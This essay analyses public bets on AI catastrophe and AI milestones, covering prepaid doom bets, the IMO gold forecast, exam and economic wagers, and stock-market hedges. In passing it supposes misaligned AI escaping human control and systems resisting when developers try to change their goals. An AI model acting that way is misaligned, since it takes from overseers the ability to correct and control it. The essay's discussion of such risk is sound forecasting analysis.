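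Yudkowsky offered the bet as a humorous attempt to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world, not as proof of what he believed. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo in its match with the champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Both times he had been on the same side as the superforecasters. Meanwhile, Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky had the idea of getting him to bet that the world would survive. The terms required Caplan to mention this purpose when he announced the bet.

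Yudkowsky therefore warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He acknowledged that people might read something into his choice, since survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for. Given his warning, the bet is poor evidence that he expected the world to end before 2030. If he loses because humanity survives, that will also be poor evidence against his view that uncontrolled AI would be fatal.

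An older, less famous bet comes closer to that view. A reader who posts as "entirelyuseless" reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human interests and the world is not destroyed. If nobody builds such an AI, he owes nothing. Ignoring interest, he expects to gain from the bet if he puts the chance that someone builds one and humanity survives below 1%. A pretender who privately gave that outcome an even chance would expect to lose $490, so this $10 bet is harder to fake than the $100 one. Its terms also don't depend on when the AI is built.

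Colbourn's bet with Grilo is much better evidence of sincerity than either of Caplan's bets, because none of the €10,000 went to Colbourn. If he were certain the world would survive and cared nothing for PauseAI, the promise would cost him about €16,700 in present money, at 5% interest. Even if he valued the donation as much as receiving the money himself, he would lose about €6,700.

However, Colbourn also said that his "major motivation is signalling". He wanted to show how serious he was and to get people who dismissed the danger to put up their own money. He thought a smaller bet would have added little to the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky. He had also hoped to bet with "enemies, not friends", preferably an effective accelerationist (a member of a loose movement that wants AI to develop faster), but he ended up betting with a fellow effective altruist who had been funding AI safety.

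One commenter under Grilo's post thought it slightly bad for people to make losing bets in public, present them as judgments about the facts, and hope that publicity for their cause would make up for the loss. They compared this to a notorious bet on the price of bitcoin, but gave Colbourn credit for being unusually open. Another agreed that this use of bets made them less useful for finding out what people believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He thought there was a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and expected his investments to more than double.

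The complaint is justified about his probability. If drawing attention to AI risk was worth €7,000 to Colbourn, he could have accepted Grilo's terms whatever he thought about extinction before 2028, and nobody else knows how much it was worth to him. But he wanted the publicity so that more people would take the danger seriously, and it is hard to see why he would pay thousands of euros for that if he didn't believe in the danger himself.

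### Should sincere pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years. He argues that they obviously would borrow this way if they took their view seriously. This is a stronger challenge than the bets because it concerns how people live and does not depend on a particular opponent or stake.

The more likely a sincere pessimist thinks the end of the world is, the more they should borrow. Imagine someone who earns the same income in each of two four-year periods and thinks there is a probability p that the world will end between them. Assume that every doubling of their spending adds the same amount to their satisfaction, so an extra dollar matters more when they are spending less. If they can borrow without interest, their best plan is to spend 2 / (2 − p) times their income in the first period. With p at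 50%, they should borrow a third of four years' pay. If the real interest rate is 10% a year, they should borrow only 12% of four years' pay, or about six months' pay.

By contrast, someone who is 99% sure of doom should borrow two-thirds of four years' pay even at 10% interest, which would leave them with about 2% of their income to live on if the world survived. Caplan's argument is therefore sound for people who are nearly certain. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on one of them, a computer science professor who gave humanity a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, the professor avoided the question.

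Someone like Colbourn, who puts the chance nearer to 50%, has much less reason to borrow, because most of the cost falls in the futures where they survive and need the money. One reader of *You can't really bet on doom* argued similarly that even if there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, it makes sense to plan for the other 5%, when retirement savings would be useful. That seems right for basic savings, although someone who believed the 95% figure should probably save less than someone who didn't.

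Lenders also limit how much a pessimist can borrow, because they want a steady income or collateral. Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan even though he owned property and investments. A pessimist who borrows against assets they already own is partly spending their savings early.

*You can't really bet on doom* offers better evidence against Caplan's inference. According to the post, a large body of research finds that a fatal diagnosis has only moderate effects on how much people donate, invest and spend, apart from medical costs. If people with good reason to believe they are dying don't go on a spending spree, the lack of one among AI pessimists is weak evidence that they don't believe what they say.

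The post attributes much of this to social pressure. People know what a normal life looks like, with a career, a house and a pension, but have no comparable model for the last years before a catastrophe. A campaigner who cashed in a pension to pay for a farewell tour and a bunker would also find it harder to persuade a policymaker. And someone who spent everything because they expected collapse by 2030 could be destitute in 2031 if the collapse came in 2032 instead.

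Caplan's test also assumes that a sincere pessimist would want to enjoy the time left, but many would rather use it to prevent the catastrophe. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher describes leaving a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier and counts the lost income as "a bet against the universe". That probably cost far more than any of Caplan's bets. But it is a less precise signal than a bet, since someone might make the same choice if they put the risk at 5%, or because they found the research more interesting. Borrowing can serve the same purpose. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish treat real interest rates as a measure of how soon the market expects transformative AI, and suggest that if the market is wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good now.

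Optimists don't fully act on their stated beliefs either. Colbourn's terms offer them a real return of about 20% a year, roughly four times the long-run return on shares. Someone who was sure that the world would survive and that Colbourn would pay should lend him as much as he would take. Colbourn said in 2024 that he would take up to $250,000, but Caplan staked $250 in 2026. Caplan may doubt that he would be repaid, or have better things to do with his money, so his small stake doesn't show that he secretly fears extinction. Similarly, pessimists who don't borrow may still believe what they say.

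### A gift with a condition

In March 2025, Colbourn and another donor tried to make such a promise easier to enforce by writing it as a gift. According to *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive then. About seven in eight people would have to die to release Colbourn, a much weaker condition than the extinction of everyone on the Earth's surface.

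bruce published a version of the agreement for others to adapt, because doubts about enforcement seemed to be discouraging people from making similar deals. The template is no guarantee that a court would enforce the promise, as bruce acknowledges. Nor does it solve the problem of security, since a valid claim is worth little against someone who has spent all their money.

Colbourn got better terms than he had from Grilo, since he promised one and a half times the original payment instead of twice that payment. At 5% interest, his break-even probability was about 26% if he thought that any catastrophe would come before the first instalment. It was about 46% if he thought that a catastrophe could come only between the two instalments, because he would then expect to make the first payment.

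These agreements would be more informative if the pessimist promised shares in an index fund instead of a fixed sum, a variation that bruce mentions. Suppose they promise twice as many shares as the original payment would have bought, with dividends included. The debt then grows at the same rate as the payment would if it were invested in the fund. For someone who would otherwise hold that fund, the break-even probability is 50% however long the agreement lasts and whatever the market does. This would remove the interest-rate bet that Caplan noticed in his wager with Yudkowsky, although a pessimist who expected to beat the market could still profit without believing in doom.

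As of December 2026, all three prepaid bets are still open, and Grilo's is the first due for repayment. The condition for the first instalment of the gift was met in July 2026, when about eight billion people were alive. Neither party appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid it.

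## Public bets on AI milestones

The three prepaid bets on the end of the world all fall due in January 2028 or later. People who disagree about AI have also bet on what it will be able to do by a certain date, and several of those bets already have a winner.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both research the dangers of AI, were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and they looked for a disagreement they could check within a few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which some of the world's strongest school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built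 before that year's contest would win gold within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. They staked "epistemic credit", Christiano's term for other people's trust in their judgment, rather than money.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, as Willison reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Both models solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, just enough for a gold medal. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the event had happened, and a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, resolved to yes.

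Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had spent months arguing over the terms. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's forecast required an AI built before the contest. One trader thought a new model that solved the 2024 problems should count if it had never seen them. Christiano responded before the 2025 contest with a long list of rules. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but the company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would have raised his forecast only to 10% if an AI could have attempted the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The announcements came within a week of the contest, so the choice of deadline made no difference.

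### What one result is worth

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

A listener who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now split their trust two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, at least on questions like this one. A listener who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him twice as much. In information theory, a ratio of two is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. Christiano published both values in bits in advance.

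The bet was always unlikely to provide much evidence about which forecaster was better. Based on their own forecasts, Christiano could expect to gain only 0.04 bits of evidence in his favor on average, and Yudkowsky 0.05. A forecaster would need about ten independent wins like Yudkowsky's in a row to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in their favor.

Christiano at first wrote that a listener should double Yudkowsky's weight, but he moved the advice to a footnote because neither man had thought carefully about the question. One reader suggested raising the weight by only 5%. The factor of two is exact for the two forecasts, but it applies to the men's wider views of AI only to the extent that those views produced the forecasts. Other things also influenced Christiano's forecast. He had competed at the IMO in 2008, and he later described his first guess, that gold by 2025 was out of the question, as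 a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. But shortly before the 2025 contest he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so his error didn't come only from his memory of the contest.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as did forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored (lower is better).

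The 2025 contest was also unusually favorable to AI models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. Older AI systems had already solved harder problems, so the medal mostly showed that the new models had become more reliable. In 2022, Christiano wrote that an AI with four contests to try would fairly probably meet one easy enough for a lucky gold. The sixth problem was the hardest by his definition, and the models' failure to solve it fits his 4% forecast.

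### Sudden or gradual progress

Christiano expected heavy investment and rapid economic growth before AI could escape human control. Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end. He noted that he had first named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and a single AI model that cost $10 trillion to train. They could not find a clean disagreement that would resolve, in Christiano's words, "before the end of days" and in which Yudkowsky made the more surprising prediction.

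Christiano said that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt jump to extremely powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. He warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving machines.

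The more gradual progress Christiano expected would still be dangerous. He already gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance, and he expected humanity to have confronted the risk of misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. Gradual progress gives people more time to notice their mistakes, but they may still fail to correct them. Either man could therefore have lost the bet without becoming less afraid.

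### What the odds leave out

Christiano and Yudkowsky published their probabilities, so anyone can calculate how much credit the winner deserves. People who bet money often publish only the odds, and then nobody can tell whether the winner deserves a tenth of a bit of credit or three bits.

| Bet | Deadline | Break-even probability for the side expecting faster progress | State in December 2026 |
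|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu against Tomás B. | 1 January 2026 | 50% | Both sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against Nathan Helm-Burger | 1 January 2030 | 75% | Both sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Caplan against Barnett | 30 January 2029 | 50% | No settlement announced |
| Marcus against Brundage | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| Litt against Besiroglu | March 2030 | 25% | Litt conceded by August 2026 |
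| Kapor against Kurzweil | End of 2029 | 50%, if they staked equal sums | No winner announced |

### Seven milestones against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong estimated a greater than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who research trends in AI, thought this was a strong overstatement. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a set deadline.

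Four of the milestones were test results: over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems; over 80% on the hardest programming tasks in the APPS collection; and a gold medal at the IMO. Another milestone was a training run of a certain size, and one way to meet it was to use $1 billion worth of hardware.

The last two were a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at nearly human speed without breaking any, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

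They offered an even-money bet on the period to January 2026, and a reader called Tomás B. took it for $500. They also offered a bet on the period to January 2030, in which the other side had to risk $3 to win $1. Nathan Helm-Burger took that bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

Another reader objected that these terms didn't contradict the post. Someone who puts the danger at 30% has no reason to accept a bet worth taking only if they are more than 50% or 75% confident. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence, so anyone who put the danger at 30% should consider the milestones much more likely. That is right, but it doesn't follow that they should put the milestones at 75%. The terms revealed little even about Barnett's own view, since he thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet and took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break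 even.

A few months after Barnett made the offer, a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier systems had. Barnett downloaded the problems, which he had known mostly from examples on blogs, and found that many were simple exercises. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

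In a retrospective, Barnett found fault with nearly every milestone. The trend in computing already pointed to a large enough training run within a few years, and most human drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still considered a sound choice. He explained in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. The loss is therefore evidence about both AI and the quality of the bet, which are hard to separate.

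In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, Barnett put the median date for transformative AI at 2047, having previously expected it around 2070. He defined that date as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% or an event of similar importance occurs. A reader argued that after losing the bet, Barnett should accept the original claim of extreme danger between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused because he saw a large gap between doing well on tests and transforming human life, and thought that regulation and war, among other things, could cause delays.

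### A mathematician's concession

Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds AI training environments, moved further. In March 2025 he bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that AI would progress rapidly.

Litt and Besiroglu described their bet differently. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt says he bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that he judged comparable to the best few of 2025, for about what human experts would cost. He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), Besiroglu specified number theory, the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics* and a computing budget of $100,000 per paper. A brilliant AI paper on geometry might therefore have met Litt's terms but not Besiroglu's. Litt was also the only judge,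 with his own money at stake.

Neither problem led to a dispute, because Litt himself decided that he had lost. After the IMO results in July 2025, he said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. But by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August that he had conceded, with three and a half years left.

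In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that specialists in computer-checked proof verified the result.

Litt's worries had changed along with his forecast. At a meeting of mathematicians in August, he told The Washington Post (2026) there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost", which is a serious fear but not a fear of human extinction.

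### Exams marked by the bettor

In January 2023, Barnett challenged Bryan Caplan to a bet on AI. Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. ChatGPT had got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of heavily promoted new technologies disappoint. He later changed his mind without conceding the bet.

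By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five of them. Caplan marks the answers himself, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam if it was flawed or the marking was unfair. Barnett paid $500 in advance. Under the written terms, Caplan owes him $500 if the AI succeeds, but that would only return Barnett's stake, so the intended payment was presumably $1,000.

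Three months later, a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-best score in the class. He had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. An AI with even odds of an A or a B on each exam would get at least five As in six only 11% of the time, so he must have started out nearly 90% sure of winning. He now put his chance of winning at 10–15%. That is about how often an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would miss the target through bad luck.

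Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answers on his blog. After the model got the top mark on an exam for a course he had never taught before, he called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. He kept the bet going because he might still win by luck and because inflation was reducing what he would have to repay. He announced his change of mind openly and in numbers, but someone watching only for a payment would have missed it.

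### Tasks that need a jury

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* has the longest list of milestones. It sets out a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks. Six are tasks ordinary adults or experts can do, such as following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages all of the first six, Brundage still needs two of these four.

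If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. Both men rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds, because Marcus's side of the bet would appeal even to someone who gave Brundage an 85% chance. Each has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins. If Brundage lost, he would give up the choice of charity and some reputation, but no extra money, so the bet is a weaker signal than a $20,000 stake would normally be.

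A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the outcome. The bettors have already made the mathematical task easier after Litt raised concerns. An AI now has to translate 20 papers out of 20, and only papers that rely on mathematics already available in computer-checkable form. Other terms remain vague. The judges may have to decide whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved "little or no human involvement", given Alpöge's part in it, and whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but their forecasts predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

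A bet on an AI milestone can take decades to settle. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that "By 2029 no computer - or "machine intelligence" - will have passed the Turing Test", with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. In this test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) restricts the conversation to text. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) describes the bet as the first long-term bet run by the Long Now Foundation.

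In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test the university had organised in London. Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass, but he rejected the claim and published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of such dubious claims. He gave up fairly little by being honest, since he had 15 years left to win properly, but his honesty gives his eventual claim of victory more weight.

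Language models have become far better at conversation, but forecasters have disagreed about whether that will be enough for Kurzweil to win his bet. In 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his side an 85% chance on a question posted by Barnett (2020), while Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July. The bet requires formal sessions with several trials and human judges, so AI could be able to pass for some time before anyone holds the required test.

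### Why the early winners are all on one side

Christiano, Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt have all lost bets against rapid progress, and Caplan expects to lose his. This list exaggerates how well the other side has done, because people who bet that AI will reach a milestone can win as soon as it does, while those who bet against it can win only at the deadline. Suppose people make ten five-year bets, and AI reaches five of the milestones, about one a year. After two years, the side expecting progress will have won about two bets and the sceptics none, although each side will eventually win five.

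The losses also overlap. Gold at the IMO was one of the seven 2022 milestones, and Litt's bet was about mathematics too, so one surprise about mathematical reasoning explains much of the list.

Neither point vindicates the sceptics' forecasts, though. Barnett and Litt conceded their bets years before the deadlines because they had seen how far AI had already come. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, noted that one week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Even without counting bets, there is strong evidence that many people underestimated the pace of AI.

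### From pace to danger

A forecast of catastrophe from powerful AI combines two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

Milestone bets mainly test beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive, rather than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Christiano said that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. With the same update, someone who thinks such an AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would raise their probability of an AI catastrophe from 12.5% to 20%. Someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand would go from 0.025% to 0.04%. Both estimates rise by a factor of 1.6, so the first is still 500 times the second.

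A milestone can also affect the second probability if it changes how abrupt people expect progress to be. Yudkowsky read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way. He said people had for decades named such a proof as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that the methods behind it should work for anything that can be tested, including "make AI better at making AI". If so, people may have less time to find and fix mistakes. But his argument also requires that the resulting systems would have harmful aims and that nobody could stop them, and the proof doesn't test either claim.

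The bettors' views on how fast AI will advance are only loosely connected to their views on how dangerous it is. In 2026, three years after GPT-4's exam results surprised him, Caplan still scoffed at the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Marcus and Brundage disagree about the pace of AI, but both worry about rapid progress, and Brundage wants "brakes". Barnett kept a median date of 2047 for transformative AI while warning that AI could be dangerous well before then.

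None of these bets includes an observable event that would let two people bet on the second probability before a catastrophe. They would need an event on which their views of the danger differ, such as whether highly capable systems resist when their developers try to change their goals.

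## Economic bets and market prices as stand-ins for catastrophe

If an AI catastrophe unfolded slowly enough, it would damage the economy before it killed everyone, and anyone who had bet on that damage could collect while still alive. Several people have therefore bet on output or unemployment, and others have looked at share and bond prices for signs that investors fear a catastrophe. These are imperfect stand-ins, because AI could transform the economy without hurting anyone, and other events, such as a war, a pandemic or a recession, could also do great damage.

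### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Bryan Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms of their bet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product (the world economy's output, adjusted for inflation) is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. The loser's payment rises with inflation.

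Karnofsky breaks even when

p × $5,000 = (1 − p) × $1,000

which gives p = 1/6, or about 17%. Discounting lowers this figure, because the loser must pay within three months of the outcome becoming clear. Karnofsky could collect as soon as output crosses either line, while Caplan has to wait until 2045. If Karnofsky thinks that any win would come about ten years before then, and money earns 2% a year after inflation, he needs only a 14% chance of winning.

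The bet covers both extremes because Karnofsky could be right about the power of AI and still lose a bet that covered only one. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year it would less than double. Growth could stay at 3% a year until 2040, and Karnofsky would still win in 2044 if it then rose to 30% a year. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

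The famine half of the bet is worth less than it seems because nobody pays if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, although a backup judge will still name a winner. A disaster that halved world output would probably kill a great many people. If it killed half of humanity at random, the chance that both men survived would be only one in four. A disaster that killed one person in ten might not halve output. So most of the money depends on rapid growth, and if Karnofsky wins that way, Caplan can pay him and still say that AI won't kill anyone.

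Caplan is also the judge, as he is in his bet with Matthew Barnett about exam grades. The wording partly offsets this conflict of interest, because Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed one of the lines, even if official statistics show otherwise. Caplan has also promised to count unusual production, such as whatever autonomous AIs might build in outer space. Karnofsky was thinking of misaligned AIs that make huge quantities of things for their own purposes without enriching or attacking humans. Ruling in his own favour would leave Caplan $6,000 better off, since he would receive $1,000 instead of paying $5,000, but he could lose the reputation for honest betting that he has spent years building.

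The bet is weak evidence that either side is sincere. Someone who privately thought AI would change nothing could take Karnofsky's side for about $670 in today's money, assuming 2% interest. Anyone who puts the chance of an upheaval below 17% would expect to gain by taking Caplan's side.

### Eight per cent unemployment

Vasco Grilo, who made the €10,000 prepaid bet with Greg Colbourn, has also bet on US unemployment. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo (2025) reports that he will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the US rate averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even on average if the probability of unemployment exceeding that threshold is one in three.

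The bet grew out of an exchange under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, where Grilo gave a median forecast of about 4% unemployment for 2027, the same as the rate in 2024. Manheim's median was above 6%. He said he was betting partly on rapid progress in AI and partly on a recession brought on by US economic policy. If AI companies kept doing well, they would probably displace workers, and if they did badly, the stock market would crash. He could therefore win because AI succeeded, because it failed, or for reasons unrelated to AI, like those that kept average unemployment above 8% from 2009 to 2012 and again in 2020.

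Manheim said the bet was close to fair by his own estimate and that he made it mostly to put his pessimism on record. One commenter, Dan Keys, objected that betting is most informative when both sides think they have a clear advantage, and that people who accept neutral odds because they are eager to bet lose most of that information. Manheim's explanation restores some of it. From the odds alone, readers could infer only that his probability was at least a third, but if the bet was nearly fair, his probability was close to a third. He added that the money would be worth more to him if he was right, which makes that estimate slightly less certain. If a dollar were worth one and a half times as much to him in a slump, he would break even at 25%.

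A bet on a statistic also relies on the people who compile it. When a reader asked what would happen if the data became unreliable, Grilo answered that they would settle the bet by the official figure. Manheim later worried that the government might change the measure or stop collecting it for political reasons, and suggested that in that case they appoint an arbiter or call off the bet. Grilo was willing to do this if they both agreed that the change was significant.

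The writer Freddie deBoer, who is sceptical about AI, offered to bet that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes him as saying he chose economic measures because people can check them, whereas they can redefine artificial general intelligence whenever it fails to arrive. DeBoer needed limits that an ordinary disaster would not breach, so he set the one for unemployment at 18%, because the rate had reached about 15% in 2020. A limit that high excludes most recessions, but it would also miss a good deal of disruption from AI.

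### Bets on protective policies

Another proposal is for pessimists to bet that governments will act to reduce the danger, for example through a US moratorium on data centres or an agreement between the United States and China about the most powerful AI systems. The winner of such a bet is more likely to be alive to spend the money than the winner of a bet on extinction.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a moratorium, and a $100 bet on it earns a profit of $400 if it passes. Those are fair odds. A pessimist thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with the moratorium and a 30% chance without it, and cares about money only if humanity survives. To that person, the bet is worth

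0.2 × 0.9 × $400 − 0.8 × 0.3 × $100 = $48

Someone who fears AI and thinks a moratorium has only an 8% chance would accept the same bet on it as someone who has no fear of AI and thinks the chance is 25%. Eagerness to bet at bad odds could therefore reveal real fear of AI, but a listener can't tell that the odds are bad without knowing how likely the bettor thinks a moratorium is.

Pessimists who want to spend their winnings on preventing a catastrophe may find it harder to choose a side. Money may be of little use to them if excellent policies pass, because the danger is then mostly over, or if nothing comes close to passing, because the cause is then hopeless. It would help most somewhere in between. A large bet on a moratorium would also give whoever took the other side of the bet a reason to lobby against the moratorium, and would tie up money that the pessimist could have spent campaigning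 for it.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked people who fear AI why they aren't betting against the stock market. The traditional way is to sell borrowed shares and buy them back later, which makes money if the price falls but risks unlimited losses if it rises. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends put options instead. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only after a steep fall. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments. He thinks most paths to disaster would include moments of great alarm when the owner could sell the puts at a profit.

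He was replying to the science writer Tom Chivers, who had said that AI would most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and would be pointless if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, defends a similar view. He has heard mostly optimistic investment advice from people worried about AI safety, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend call options on share indexes, which pay if prices rise sharply. These people believe that AI will be transformative and that it might kill everyone, but only the first belief much affects what to buy. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the safety view that it isn't more clearly distinct from optimism about AI.

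Cowen dismisses such purchases as easy bets, because shares tend to earn a normal return even if the buyer is wrong about AI. He is right that owning Nvidia shares doesn't show fear of AI, but owning puts wouldn't either, because they would also pay off if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. Yglesias points out that for an investor, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is all hype. Anyone who knew only that someone had bought puts on the stock market could reasonably take them for an AI sceptic.

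Puts can be a poor investment even for someone who is sincerely worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $5,000 buys a year of puts that pay $100,000 in a crash, so the buyer breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5%. Ordinary crashes have a 3% chance each year, and sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. Someone who sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, or about 2% a year, might expect half of such catastrophes to begin with a crash. They would then put the total chance of a crash at 4% a year and expect to get back only $4,000. With the same assumptions, someone who saw an 80% chance of catastrophe within ten years, or about 15% a year, would expect more than $10,000. Cowen's challenge is therefore strong against people who are nearly certain of doom and expect visible warnings, but much weaker against those who see a smaller but still serious risk.

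Cowen could answer that people sensibly buy insurance even though they expect to lose money on it. That is true, but it gives anyone who fears a crash a reason to buy puts, whatever they think would cause the crash.

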